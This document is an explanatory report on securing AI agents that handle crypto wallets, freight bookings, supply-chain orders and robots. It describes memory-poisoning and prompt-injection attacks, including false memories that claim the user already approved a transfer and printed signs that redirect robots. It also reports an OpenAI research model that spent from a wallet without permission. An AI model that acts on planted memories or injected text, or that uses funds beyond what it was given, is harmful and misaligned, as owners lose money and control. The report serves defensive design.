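Claude almost never obeyed an injected instruction but often acted on a false memory, even after a warning. Having it ask the user for confirmation before acting helped more than the warning but left many tasks unfinished, probably because the test had no user to answer. The model also decided whether to ask, and some planted memories in the benchmark included a claim that the user had already approved the action. A confirmation step enforced by ordinary code would still require the user's approval.

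These rates cover only the last step of an attack, because the tests put the false memory directly into the model's input. They don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in planting it or how often the agent would retrieve it. The tested models are also old, but Wang and Saxena note that injections hidden in outside material still succeed against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that research teams demonstrated four attacks within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory.

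Training worked much better than prompts. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added, along with 3,000 normal tasks. On simple one-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 1.7%, or 2 of 121 attacks, and the model completed normal tasks slightly more often than before. The training adds no inline check, so it does not delay the agent's actions. However, the test attacks resembled those in the training, and a determined attacker would try others. Even at 1.7%, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough to empty a wallet that has no transfer limits.

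### Limits that the agent cannot change

Anyone who has the key to an ordinary crypto account can transfer money out of it. If the agent's own software enforces the spending limit, an attacker who steals the key can bypass that limit. A contract wallet avoids this by holding the money in a program on the blockchain, which checks each transfer against preset rules. The owner can change those rules with a separate key, which is kept where the agent can't reach it.

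Keeping keys out of an agent's reach also guards against agents that misuse funds without being attacked. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model that needed test coins found a funded wallet and spent from it without permission, though the coins had little real value.

Four kinds of rule suit these wallets. The delays below are rough estimates, apart from the time lock, which the owner sets.

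| Rule | Delay for a transfer within the rule | Delay for other transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Almost none | Until the cap resets or the owner raises it |
| List of allowed recipients | Almost none | Until the owner adds the address |
| Second signature | About a second from software, minutes to hours from a person | The signer refuses |
| Time lock | The full lock, for example 24 hours | The owner cancels during the lock |

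A spending cap needs a daily limit as well as a limit per transfer, since an attacker could stay under the transfer limit by making many small transfers. For a thinly traded token like Lobstar Wilde's, a cap in dollars depends on an unreliable price, so a cap on the number of tokens or the share of the holding is safer.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the redirected transfers in ElizaOS, because the attacker's address would not have been on it. Such a list suits a trading agent that deals with a few exchanges, but it would make Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers impossible. Patlan and colleagues point out that it is also cumbersome for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker may be able to edit it. The list also does not prevent a bad purchase through an approved exchange. One of their false memories was an instruction to buy a token called PHISH instead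 of ETH. False news could also lead an agent to make a bad purchase, as it did with the stock-trading agents, so the owner should also limit which tokens the agent can buy.

A second signature requirement means the wallet needs approval from two keys, only one of which the agent can use. The second signer must see the actual recipient and amount. If a person approves the agent's summary instead, a deceived agent can describe a transfer to the attacker as the payment the user requested.

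A time lock creates the reversibility window that a blockchain lacks. The contract announces a large transfer and carries it out only after a delay, during which the owner can cancel it. Suppose that an owner takes m hours on average to notice a bad transfer, and is equally likely to notice it in any hour. The chance of catching it during a lock of t hours is

P(caught) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If m is four hours, a one-hour lock catches 22% of bad transfers and a 24-hour lock catches over 99%. Even a long lock doesn't help if the owner never checks for transfers, so the wallet should send an alert when the lock starts.

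An owner can combine these rules in a wallet that might let an agent send anyone up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, and hold larger transfers for 24 hours. An ordinary gift from Lobstar Wilde would go through at once, but the 52 million tokens would wait, and Pash could cancel the transfer. If an attacker controlled the agent for three days before anyone noticed, the immediate transfers could total no more than $6,000.

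Some crypto transactions can't wait a day. A borrower whose collateral is losing value may have only minutes to add more before the lending program sells it. The owner can approve that program as a recipient in advance, with a separate cap on transfers to it, so that the agent can add collateral immediately. A bot that competes for trades within one block can't wait for a person to approve each trade, but it can trade through approved exchanges while withdrawals to new addresses stay under a time lock.

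### Who bears the loss

Customers who lose money may depend on the company's willingness to reimburse them. Bankr promised full reimbursement after an attacker got into 14 of its users' wallets in May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Finder examined the terms of five investment platforms that offer AI agents, including the crypto exchange Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

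Fortune (2026) describes a proposal to arrange compensation in advance. The company offering the agent would have to post collateral before the agent could use a customer's funds, and an underwriter could charge a premium to cover losses from the agent's failures. This would not recover stolen coins, but it would give the underwriter a reason to check whether the wallet has a cap.

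## Freight: stolen accounts, diverted loads and automated booking

Stolen freight, like stolen crypto, is hard to get back. But freight is usually booked hours before it moves, which gives a broker time to check who is coming to collect it. Thieves already steal loads by taking over the accounts of real trucking companies. In the cases below, the thieves were people using ordinary software, and the companies they targeted were not using AI agents to book. Some shippers are starting to use agents for booking.

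### How a load gets booked

In US trucking, the shipper is the company with goods to move and the carrier is the company with the truck. Shippers often hire a broker, which finds a carrier, negotiates the rate and keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges.

Suppose a broker has a load of soft drinks to move from Memphis to Atlanta. It may first offer the load to carriers it knows. If they are full, it posts the load on a load board, an online marketplace where carriers look for work. Carriers reply by phone, email or an online bid. The broker chooses one, agrees on a rate and sends a pickup number, which the driver gives at the warehouse to collect the drinks.

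Brokers and carriers both have reason to hurry. An empty truck earns nothing, so its dispatcher may be talking to several brokers at once and will take the first good offer. A carrier that hesitates can lose the load to a rival. An attractive load can therefore go within minutes, often to a company the broker has never dealt with. Donna Lemm told the US Senate on behalf of the American Trucking Associations that load boards have made it normal to do business with strangers, which makes it easier for criminals to pose as carriers (Lemm, 2025, *Statement of Donna Lemm*).

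### How intruders steal loads through real accounts

In November 2025 the security company Proofpoint described a group that breaks into trucking companies to steal cargo. An alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), describes much the same scheme:

1. The intruders take over an account on a load board and post fake loads, sometimes tens of thousands of them.
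2. When a carrier asks about one, they send a link to what looks like a standard contract. The link installs remote-access software of the kind that IT departments use.
3. Through the carrier's own accounts, they bid on real loads.
4. They pass each load they win to another driver, who may not know about the theft, and change the destination on the paperwork. Accomplices then move the goods to another truck.

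Proofpoint's *Remote access, real cargo* counted nearly two dozen such campaigns in about two months, against targets from family businesses to large transport firms. It also found a Reddit post describing an attack that matched the pattern. The intruders deleted the company's existing bookings, blocked notifications to its dispatcher and booked loads in its name. They also added their own device to the dispatcher's phone extension, so a broker who called the correct number might have reached the thieves.

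Proofpoint later let the same group into a decoy computer network and watched for more than a month. According to *Beyond the breach*, the intruders installed several remote-access tools, so that losing one would not shut them out. They then searched for access to banks, fuel cards, payment services and load boards. Proofpoint used these searches and the group's earlier campaigns to infer that it aimed to steal cargo, since the decoy did not imitate a carrier and the intruders diverted no loads from it. They ran some scripts but also worked by hand, for example by opening PayPal in the decoy's browser three days after breaking in.

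An AI agent that books loads would be exposed to the same scheme. The bid comes from a real carrier's account, with a genuine safety record and insurance, so the message can look completely normal.

### How much thieves take

In November 2026 the US Department of Transportation sent Congress a report on cargo theft. Its summary, *Trend Analysis and Strategies to Counter Cargo Theft in the United States* (2026), puts confirmed losses in 2025 at $725 million, 60% more than in 2024. The FBI gives the same figure, as does CargoNet, a theft-reporting service owned by the insurance-data company Verisk, in *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026). All three figures probably come from the same count. The department checked its findings against CargoNet's data, and CargoNet's total includes Canada.

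The averages differ, however. CargoNet's is $273,990 per theft, which is its $725 million total divided by 2,646 confirmed thefts, while the department's is a declared value of $107,222 per stolen load. At the department's average, $725 million would mean about 6,800 stolen loads, nearly twice the number of incidents of all kinds that CargoNet recorded, so the department must have taken its average from a different set of thefts.

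Other estimates are many times higher, partly because CargoNet counts only what companies report. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a trucking research group, found that companies may not report smaller thefts, to avoid higher insurance premiums. For *The Fight Against Cargo Theft* (2025), ATRI surveyed 95 carriers and 28 logistics firms, including brokers, and estimated from their answers about 2023 that theft costs the industry as much as $6.6 billion a year. CargoNet's total for 2023 was $332 million. ATRI's estimate includes indirect costs, and companies that had suffered thefts may have been more likely to answer the survey.

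Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026) reports that experts put actual losses at 10 to 15 times the confirmed $725 million, or roughly $7 billion to $11 billion. Lemm cites an insurance-industry estimate of $15 billion to $35 billion but does not explain how the insurers reached it. The confirmed figure is best read as a minimum.

Thieves have since turned to more valuable loads. In the first nine months of 2026, reported incidents fell by 25% while losses rose by 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). The share of thefts in which someone collects a load by deception rose from 18% to about 25% in the third quarter.

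More than two-thirds of cargo thefts are still physical, such as break-ins to parked trailers, according to Commercial Carrier Journal. But logistics firms told ATRI that 62.5% of their thefts involved fraud, compared with 20.3% for carriers. Fraud is therefore the main theft risk for the companies that arrange bookings, which also have the most to gain from automating them.

### What a negotiating agent gives away

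In February 2026, the software company project44 announced an agent that finds carriers for shippers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) counts it among the first commercial agents of this kind. An agent that also negotiates has to read messages from carriers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. It also holds figures that a carrier would like to know, such as the most the broker will pay.

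One way to limit the damage is to take the price out of the model's hands. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested a fixed formula that sets every offer. A language model can put the offers into words but cannot change them. In round t of a negotiation with at most T rounds, the broker offers

offer = floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

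where the floor is the lowest rate it would propose and the target is the rate it hopes to settle at. The value of β sets how fast the broker gives ground, and it depends on the gap between the two:

β = 3 / (gap as a percentage of the floor)

If the floor is $2,000 and the target is $2,120, the gap is 6% and β is 0.5. By round 5 of 10, the broker has offered only $2,030, a quarter of the way to its target. If the target is $2,030, the gap is 1.5% and β is 2, and by the same round the broker has gone 71% of the way, to about $2,021. The broker concedes quickly when it has little to gain from holding out. If the target changes during the talks, the formula continues from the last offer and never goes below it, since carriers see a withdrawn offer as bad faith.

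Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that set its own prices. They tested both in negotiations with scripted carriers over invented loads.

| Result | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Share of the price range saved, when there was a deal | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Times the broker lowered its own offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

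The difference in deals is small enough to be chance, but the difference in savings is too large for that, at about $29 on a load with a $600 price range. The savings difference may overstate how much the model conceded. The model closed 33% of its negotiations with the most stubborn carriers, compared with 4% for the formula, and those extra deals were probably expensive ones that lowered its average savings. The model's prompt also didn't tell it not to lower an offer, so a better prompt might have prevented many of the withdrawals.

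The model's prompt contained the broker's target and maximum rate, with an instruction not to reveal them. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the model leaked them and did not test prompt injection. They argue from the formula's design that it resists such attacks because it never reads the carrier's messages. This is mostly right, since a message claiming that head office has approved $5,000 cannot raise the formula's offer. But the formula still needs the carrier's asking rate as an input, and if a model extracts that number from an email, an attacker could try to make it extract the wrong one. Having the carrier type its rate into a form would prevent this.

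Controlling the price also does nothing to stop theft, because a thief who never intends to deliver can agree to any rate. Such a thief looks like the cooperative carriers in the experiment. The formula reached a deal with those carriers every time, and the model did so 97.6% of the time.

A carrier's agent can fall for the reverse trick, in which thieves who need a truck offer honest carriers far more than the market rate. In ATRI's report, a manager at the broker C.H. Robinson warns that $700 for a 30-mile trip is a sign of fraud. An agent told to find the best-paying loads would rank that load first.

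### Which carriers agents choose

Ezaki and colleagues simulated a market in which 50 shippers' agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each load, an agent saw the carriers' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities, and ranked its top three. If the first choice was full, the load went to the second, or to the third if the second was also full.

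The agents tended to choose the same carriers from the first day. With one set of carriers, up to 38 of the 50 agents sent their first request to the same one, the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. Models from all three companies chose it most often. It could not carry every load, so it turned some away and raised its price, and the agents switched to other carriers. In runs with OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on day one and 42% by the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18%.

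The information on display changed this in some cases:

- Showing how much room each carrier had left that day cut the top three's share by about a third, to 29%, and doubled the shippers' average gain.
- Showing 20 carriers instead of 10 raised the share sharply for the OpenAI and Google models, mainly because the same favourite then appeared on more lists. Anthropic's model did not become more concentrated.
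- Replacing customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability made no detectable difference, and neither did showing popularity or mixing the three companies' models.

These agents shared one prompt and differed only in their stated priorities, so real companies' agents would probably agree less. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, which may be why better information about reliability changed so little.

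The simulation had no dishonest carriers, but a thief would want to imitate the kind of carrier its agents preferred. An intruder who takes over an established carrier's account gets its good ratings and can also offer a low price. Thieves can also buy carriers, and Verisk reports that many complex schemes depend on acquiring ones with a strong history of completed loads. If agents at many companies prefer the same profile, one stolen account could attract a large share of their loads.

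The capacity limit that spread out the loads in the simulation might not stop a thief either, because an impostor who passes loads to other people's drivers can keep accepting them after an honest carrier would have run out of trucks. If carriers reported their own remaining space, an impostor could also claim to have plenty, and the display that worked best in the experiment would then bring it more loads.

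### Why a proper identity check is slower than a booking

To check that a bid is genuine, a broker has to reach the carrier through contact details that the bidder did not supply. C.H. Robinson's manager advises hanging up and dialling the number on the carrier's website, or one the broker has used before. Someone at the carrier then has to answer, find the dispatcher and confirm the booking.

Suppose the call to check a carrier takes 20 minutes on average, while an honest carrier waits 10 minutes before taking another load (both figures are invented). A broker that makes the call before every booking will lose many honest carriers. An agent that negotiates in 30 seconds doesn't shorten the call, because the delay is at the other end. If rival brokers also use agents, carriers will get other offers sooner, and brokers will have even less time to check them before booking.

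Agents could also remove a limit on when thieves can work. Verisk (2026) counted 55 thefts on the Fridays before Labor Day from 2021 to 2025, but 24 on the Saturdays and 28 on the Sundays. Verisk thinks this fits the growth of theft by deception, which depends on people being at work and answering the phone. A booking agent works all weekend, so a thief could use a carrier's name to win a load from it on Saturday, when the carrier is closed and cannot confirm or deny the booking, and collect the load on Tuesday morning.

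### Using the hours before pickup

The broker can avoid most of this conflict by booking at once and withholding the pickup number until it finishes its checks. Cancelling a booking costs little. But once a thief's truck has left, the owner will probably not get the goods back, since companies never recover 73.5% of stolen cargo, according to a summary of ATRI's survey. Logistics firms in the survey said half of their thefts happened at the customer's pickup location. The broker therefore has until pickup, rather than booking, to finish the identity check.

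To keep the shipment on schedule as well, the broker needs enough time to find another truck if the check fails. The latency budget is then

B = time from booking to pickup − time to find a replacement

If the broker books the soft drinks at 10:00 for collection at 15:00, and a replacement takes 90 minutes to find, the broker has three and a half hours for checks. For a load booked an hour before pickup, B is negative. The broker can still prevent the theft by refusing to release the goods, but the goods will leave late.

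Several checks fit into those hours. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | What it can catch | How a thief might pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares the email address and phone number with those from earlier loads | Under a second | Lookalike addresses and new phone numbers | By using the carrier's real email account |
| Software looks for recent changes to the carrier's federal registration and insurance | Seconds | Contact details that the thief has replaced | By making the changes long in advance |
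| A person calls a number that the broker already had | Minutes to hours | Bookings the carrier knows nothing about | By controlling the carrier's phone system |
| Warehouse staff compare the driver, number plate and carrier name on the truck with the booking | Minutes | A truck from a different company | By forging documents and signs |

The second check matters because, as the FBI warns, thieves change carriers' contact details in the federal register, so a broker who looks up a number there may call the thief. Each check has a weakness, but a thief would have to get past all of them for the same load. The broker should use the phone call to get the truck details for the warehouse, since an intruder in the carrier's account could enter a substitute truck's details in it.

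If a call costs $8 in staff time and catches half of all impostors, it pays for itself when more than about one booking in 17,000 is fraudulent, based on CargoNet's average loss. With the Department of Transportation's lower average, the threshold is about one in 6,700. These estimates leave out the cost of wrongly stopping honest carriers, which comes mostly from late trucks. A broker without enough staff to call about every load could start with valuable loads and with carriers whose details have changed recently.

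Ordinary code should store the pickup number and release it only after the checks are on record. An agent that has never received the number cannot reveal it, so a prompt injection in a carrier's email might let an attacker book the load but not collect it.

### Loads diverted after pickup

Some thieves wait until a genuine carrier has collected the load, then change the delivery address or contact. Verisk warns that this can get past controls that check only the carrier's identity. This kind of theft held steady in the second quarter of 2026 while several other kinds fell, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026).

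The broker can guard against this by fixing the delivery address at pickup. Ordinary code would reject any later change until a person had confirmed it with the shipper, using a phone number the broker had before the booking. Some changes are genuine, for instance when a warehouse is full, and a driver might wait an hour or two for an answer. For most goods that delay does far less harm than losing the load, but fresh food and urgently needed medicine leave less time to wait.

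## Ordering agents in a supply chain: how one bad order spreads, and what a halt costs

An ordering agent reads a firm's stock and sales figures and decides how much to reorder. Suppliers treat each order as a sign of what customers want, so one bad order can lead them to order badly too. The experiments below used AI agents but no attackers. The section also covers a real attack in 2024 on the software company Blue Yonder, which stopped ordinary ordering software that supermarkets relied on.

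### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Researchers often study this problem with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer down the chain and order more from the firm above, except the factory, which brews its own. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs a player 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00.

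Suppose that customers buy 100 cases a week and every firm keeps one week of its latest orders in stock. Sales then rise to 110 and stay there. The retailer orders 110 cases to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees an order of 120, so it orders 120 plus another 20, and so on up the chain. Ignoring the delays, the orders are:

| | Before | Week of the rise | Next week |
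|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Factory (cases brewed) | 100 | 260 | 0 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory more than double its output and then stop. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Delays make it worse, because each firm has to hold enough stock to cover the wait. Players also make it worse when they forget about beer already on its way and order it again.

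### Low average costs, but unpredictable runs

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of student teams. The best setup, a small model with shared sales data and a budget cap, had an average cost of 652 over 20 weeks, 80% below the students' average of 3,207. But a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The agents' average was 62% below the median team's cost of 1,735 and slightly below the best team's cost of 696. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had costs more than twice the students' average when it had neither the shared data nor the budget cap.

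The averages also hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand and prompts.

| Agents | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
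| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

In any given week, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences grew over time. Long and colleagues call this growth agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it.

Their mathematical model explains how small differences grow. Let σ² be the variance of the random part of each agent's stock target, and let Γ, which is above 1, be the factor by which each firm amplifies the variance of the orders it receives. If demand is fixed, the variance of the orders from the k-th firm in the chain is at least

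2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1))

With Γ = 2, this gives at least 2σ² for the retailer, 6σ² for the wholesaler, 14σ² for the distributor and 30σ² for the factory. As a simplification, the model allows firms to place negative orders.

People often try to reduce a model's random errors by asking it the same question many times and using the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the runs still differed widely. They argue that the models have no stable ordering policy, so the extra answers repeat the same faulty reasoning, such as ignoring beer already on its way. But shared errors alone would make all the runs bad in the same way, so some randomness must remain after the vote and grow as it moves up the chain.

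*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger differences in a similar game with three small models. Four agents supplied customers who bought about 12 units per period, and in half the games a fire stopped the top supplier's production for three periods. When Amar repeated games with GPT-6 Luna using the same demand, the variance of one firm's orders changed by a factor of up to 17. With only three demand patterns, the effect of the fire on a particular model could disappear on a rerun.

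The models' orders in this game varied much more than customer demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the top supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A variance 25 times as large means that typical swings are five times as large. Much of the extra variation came from ordering in batches. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed a large order, although small orders cost no more per unit.

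Not all agents behave like this. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that agents reproduced the bullwhip effect but placed much steadier orders than people did. In another study, agents were told how customer demand varied, and in normal conditions their orders swung less than demand did.

### What made the orders steadier

Long and colleagues' budget cap is a hard limit like the ones on brokers' orders. It stopped the agents from spending more than a fixed total of twice customer demand over the game. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. But someone has to choose the cap before knowing what customers will buy, and a cap that is too tight would cause shortages when demand really rises.

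Further training lowered costs more. Long and colleagues had the model play many games with invented demand, then trained it to make the decisions from lower-cost games more often. One model learned from all four positions in the chain. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than without this training. Independent companies that keep their costs secret would probably have to train separately, so they might not get these savings.

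Fixed rules worked well in MANGO Arena too. Ordinary code blocked any order that exceeded a truck's capacity, the company's cash or the supplier's capacity. The models proposed orders over these limits only 9 times in 864 decisions, so nearly all the orders behind the bullwhip effect were within the limits, as most of Knight Capital's individual orders were.

### How agents respond to an uncertain warning

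*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested how ordering agents react to news that may turn out to be wrong. The supply chain had an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers bought an average of four units a day. On day 11, all four firms received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and both figures were accurate.

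Orders took four days to arrive, so only those that the importer placed by day 12 could get through before the port closed. A three-day closure would cost the importer about 12 units of supply. A simple rule is to raise its stock by the expected loss:

extra stock = chance of closure × days closed × daily demand = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

The table compares a chain that follows this rule with chains run by four models. The first column covers cases where the update raised the risk to 70%.

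| Chain | Extra units ordered during the warning | Average effect of the warning on cost | Share of the extra cost from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14.0 | −2.0 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 44% |

Without a typhoon, the chains' costs ranged from about 590 to 1,050. The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand patterns tested, but its effect on Terra and Sol could be due to chance. The models ran with little reasoning, so a higher reasoning setting might give different results.

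Retailers and wholesalers also stocked up in most of the chains, although the port didn't supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, this caused the shortage the agents were trying to avoid, because the wholesaler took stock from the importer before and during the closure. The importer's backlog was three times as large as when the closure came without warning. Sonnet also gave goods already on their way at most 27% of the weight they should have had, compared with 47% to 90% for the other models and 34% for people in an earlier experiment.

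When the update lowered the risk, Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered more than usual that day. Most of their extra stock was already on order by then, and the rules did not allow cancellations.

### What an attacker could do

None of these experiments includes an attacker, and no published study appears to have planted false orders or forecasts in a goods supply chain run by AI agents. The claim that an attacker could exploit the bullwhip effect is therefore an inference.

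If an attacker added ten false sales to the retailer's records in the earlier example, the factory would brew 260 cases that week, as it did when the sales were real. Checking who sent the order would not help the wholesaler, because the order would really come from the retailer, whose records were already false when it placed the order.

The typhoon results were similar. When the update lowered the risk and the port stayed open, the warning still added 28 to 144 to the cost of the agents' chains. As with false news about shares, the agents could not tell a forged warning from a real one by its wording. Joo and colleagues also cite a simulation of drug shortages in which early alerts more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers.

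The experiment closest to an attack is in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), where a manufacturer's agent sent a demand forecast that the supplier's agent could not verify. The supplier's agent adjusted its capacity to match the forecast when it ran on Qwen-72B, a large open model, but failed to use the forecast when it ran on the much smaller LLaMA-3B. An agent that makes good use of a partner's forecasts may therefore be easier to mislead with a false one.

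In Long and colleagues' tests, showing all four agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. Sharing this data could also make an attack easier, because one false figure in the feed would reach every firm at once.

Real chains may amplify false orders much less than simulated ones. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) found that variance grew 427-fold in a simulated semiconductor chain, but that the bullwhip effect was 155 times as severe in simulated data as in real data. Amplification also depends on the ordering rule. In the typhoon study, a fixed formula passed normal demand up the chain almost unchanged. An attacker would do less damage to a firm that used such a formula and let its agent make only small adjustments.

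### Why bad orders take weeks to notice

An ordering agent that reorders once a day or once a week has hours for checks, while a trading agent may have seconds. But a bad order can look harmless until the goods arrive. In Long and colleagues' version of the game, unwanted beer takes at least three weeks to reach the retailer. If an attacker adds $10,000 to the agent's order every week, the agent will have ordered $30,000 of extra beer before the first case of it arrives. The false demand also takes three weeks to reach the factory, where it looks like ordinary growth in sales.

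Most of the loss therefore builds up before anyone notices surplus stock, so software should check orders as the agent places them. It can compare each order with recent sales, the stock on hand and the goods already on their way. A person can then take an hour to look into any unusual order. The comparison has to use a separate record of sales, such as card payments, to catch false sales.

An attacker could still avoid notice by inflating every order slightly. Suppose weekly orders for a product normally vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and the attacker adds 5%. That is too small to detect in a single order. The average of n orders varies by 10%/√n, so the extra 5% reaches three standard errors only when n is 36. That takes 36 weeks for one product, but only one week if the attacker inflates 36 products at once and their normal variations are independent. The monitor should therefore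 check the combined orders for many products as well as each order.

How long the firm has to correct a mistake depends on its supplier. If the supplier accepts cancellations until it loads the truck, the firm can place an order on time and finish checking it later, as a freight broker can between booking and pickup. If orders are binding immediately, the firm has to finish checking them before it places them.

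### What happened when Blue Yonder's software stopped

Stopping an ordering agent leaves shops without fresh food within days, because they keep selling while no orders go out. The attack on Blue Yonder, whose software forecasts demand, places orders and runs warehouses for large retailers, gives an idea of the disruption. On 21 November 2024, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, disrupted the systems the company ran for its customers. Blue Yonder's *Customer Update* (2024) reported on 1 December that several customers were back online, and on 12 December that most were.

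The British supermarket chain Morrisons had to shut down its warehouse system and could not see its stock for four days, according to LBC (2025). It began ordering manually, and The Stack reported shortages of fruit and vegetables in many shops. One supplier told The Grocer that all its chilled orders for the day had been cancelled. Morrisons warned the smaller shops it supplies that they might get as little as 60% of some lines. Two months later, product availability in its own shops had still not fully recovered.

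Morrisons' like-for-like sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, grew by 4.9% in the quarter before the attack (Morrisons, 2025). Growth fell to 2.1% in the quarter of the attack (Morrisons, later update, 2025), then recovered to 3.9% (The Independent). On sales of about £4 billion a quarter, the drop of 2.8 percentage points is worth roughly £110 million in sales, though much less in profit. The attack probably didn't cause all of the drop, because Leonards reports in *Learning from failure* that a separate computer failure hit Morrisons two days before Christmas.

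This was an attack on ordinary software, and nobody chose to shut the software down as a precaution. An operator who switches off a suspect ordering agent would be better off than Morrisons in some ways, because the stock records and the warehouse system might still work. But if the agent had taken over the ordering completely, staff would have similar trouble deciding what to buy for thousands of products.

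### What a manual fallback needs

A kill switch for an ordering agent should hand ordering over to another method, because if orders simply stopped, suppliers would take it to mean that demand had vanished. In MANGO Arena's first round, 30 calls to the models failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order for zero units. This made the bullwhip effect look larger than the agents' decisions alone would have.

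The simplest substitute is to order what the firm has just sold. In MANGO Arena, a script that did this kept customers fully supplied and added almost no variation, except at the top supplier during the fire. Another option is an order-up-to formula, which refills stock to a fixed level. In normal weather in the typhoon study, the formula cost less than all four chains run by language models, by margins ranging from small (against Terra) to large (against Sonnet).

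Either rule needs recent sales or stock figures, which the fallback should keep where the main system cannot alter them. The Stack quotes a security researcher who said, without giving a source, that the attackers who hit Blue Yonder deleted the company's backups before locking its data centres. Staff also need to practise working by hand, since it is expensive even when it succeeds. After a 2025 cyberattack on Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, Vox Markets reported that manual processes had raised the retailer's waste and logistics costs.

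The operator can halt the agent's orders product by product. Orders for tinned food with two weeks of stock can wait while someone investigates, but chilled food may need a replacement order the same day. For products in between, software could let the agent continue while capping each order at slightly more than recent sales.

Restarting the agent is also risky, because it may see low stock and try to replace everything at once. After the fire in MANGO Arena, the textbook ordering formula called for an order larger than a truck could carry. A temporary cap on order size would spread the restocking over several deliveries, so that suppliers do not mistake it for a jump in demand.

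## Delivery vehicles and robots that obey written signs

A van approaching a pedestrian can't wait even a second or two for a security check, though a stock order can wait an hour. Some robots and drones use language models to choose a route or a task, and these models can read any text in the camera's view. Researchers have shown that a printed sign can change what such a machine does. They ran all the attacks below in simulations or laboratories, and none involved a commercial delivery vehicle.

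### How little time a moving machine has

Suppose a machine moving at speed v sees an obstacle at distance d, and braking reduces its speed by a metres per second every second. The time left before it must start braking is

T = d/v − v/(2a)

A van travelling at 50 km/h that sees a pedestrian 25 metres ahead has about 0.8 seconds to start braking if it is to stop in time, assuming it decelerates at 7 m/s². A pavement robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 0.3 seconds when someone steps out one metre in front of it, assuming it decelerates at 2 m/s². These figures are illustrative, but most language models would need longer than that just to answer.

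Other decisions in the same vehicle can wait. A van that receives a new delivery address can usually stay on its old route for a minute while software checks the change. A designer can therefore use a slow check on the destination, but needs a very fast one on braking.

### The slow planner and the fast controller

According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a language model usually breaks a request into steps, and other software translates these into motor commands. Sensors then report the result to the model, which can revise its plan. Because the model is slow, many designers add a fast controller that keeps the machine moving between the model's outputs.

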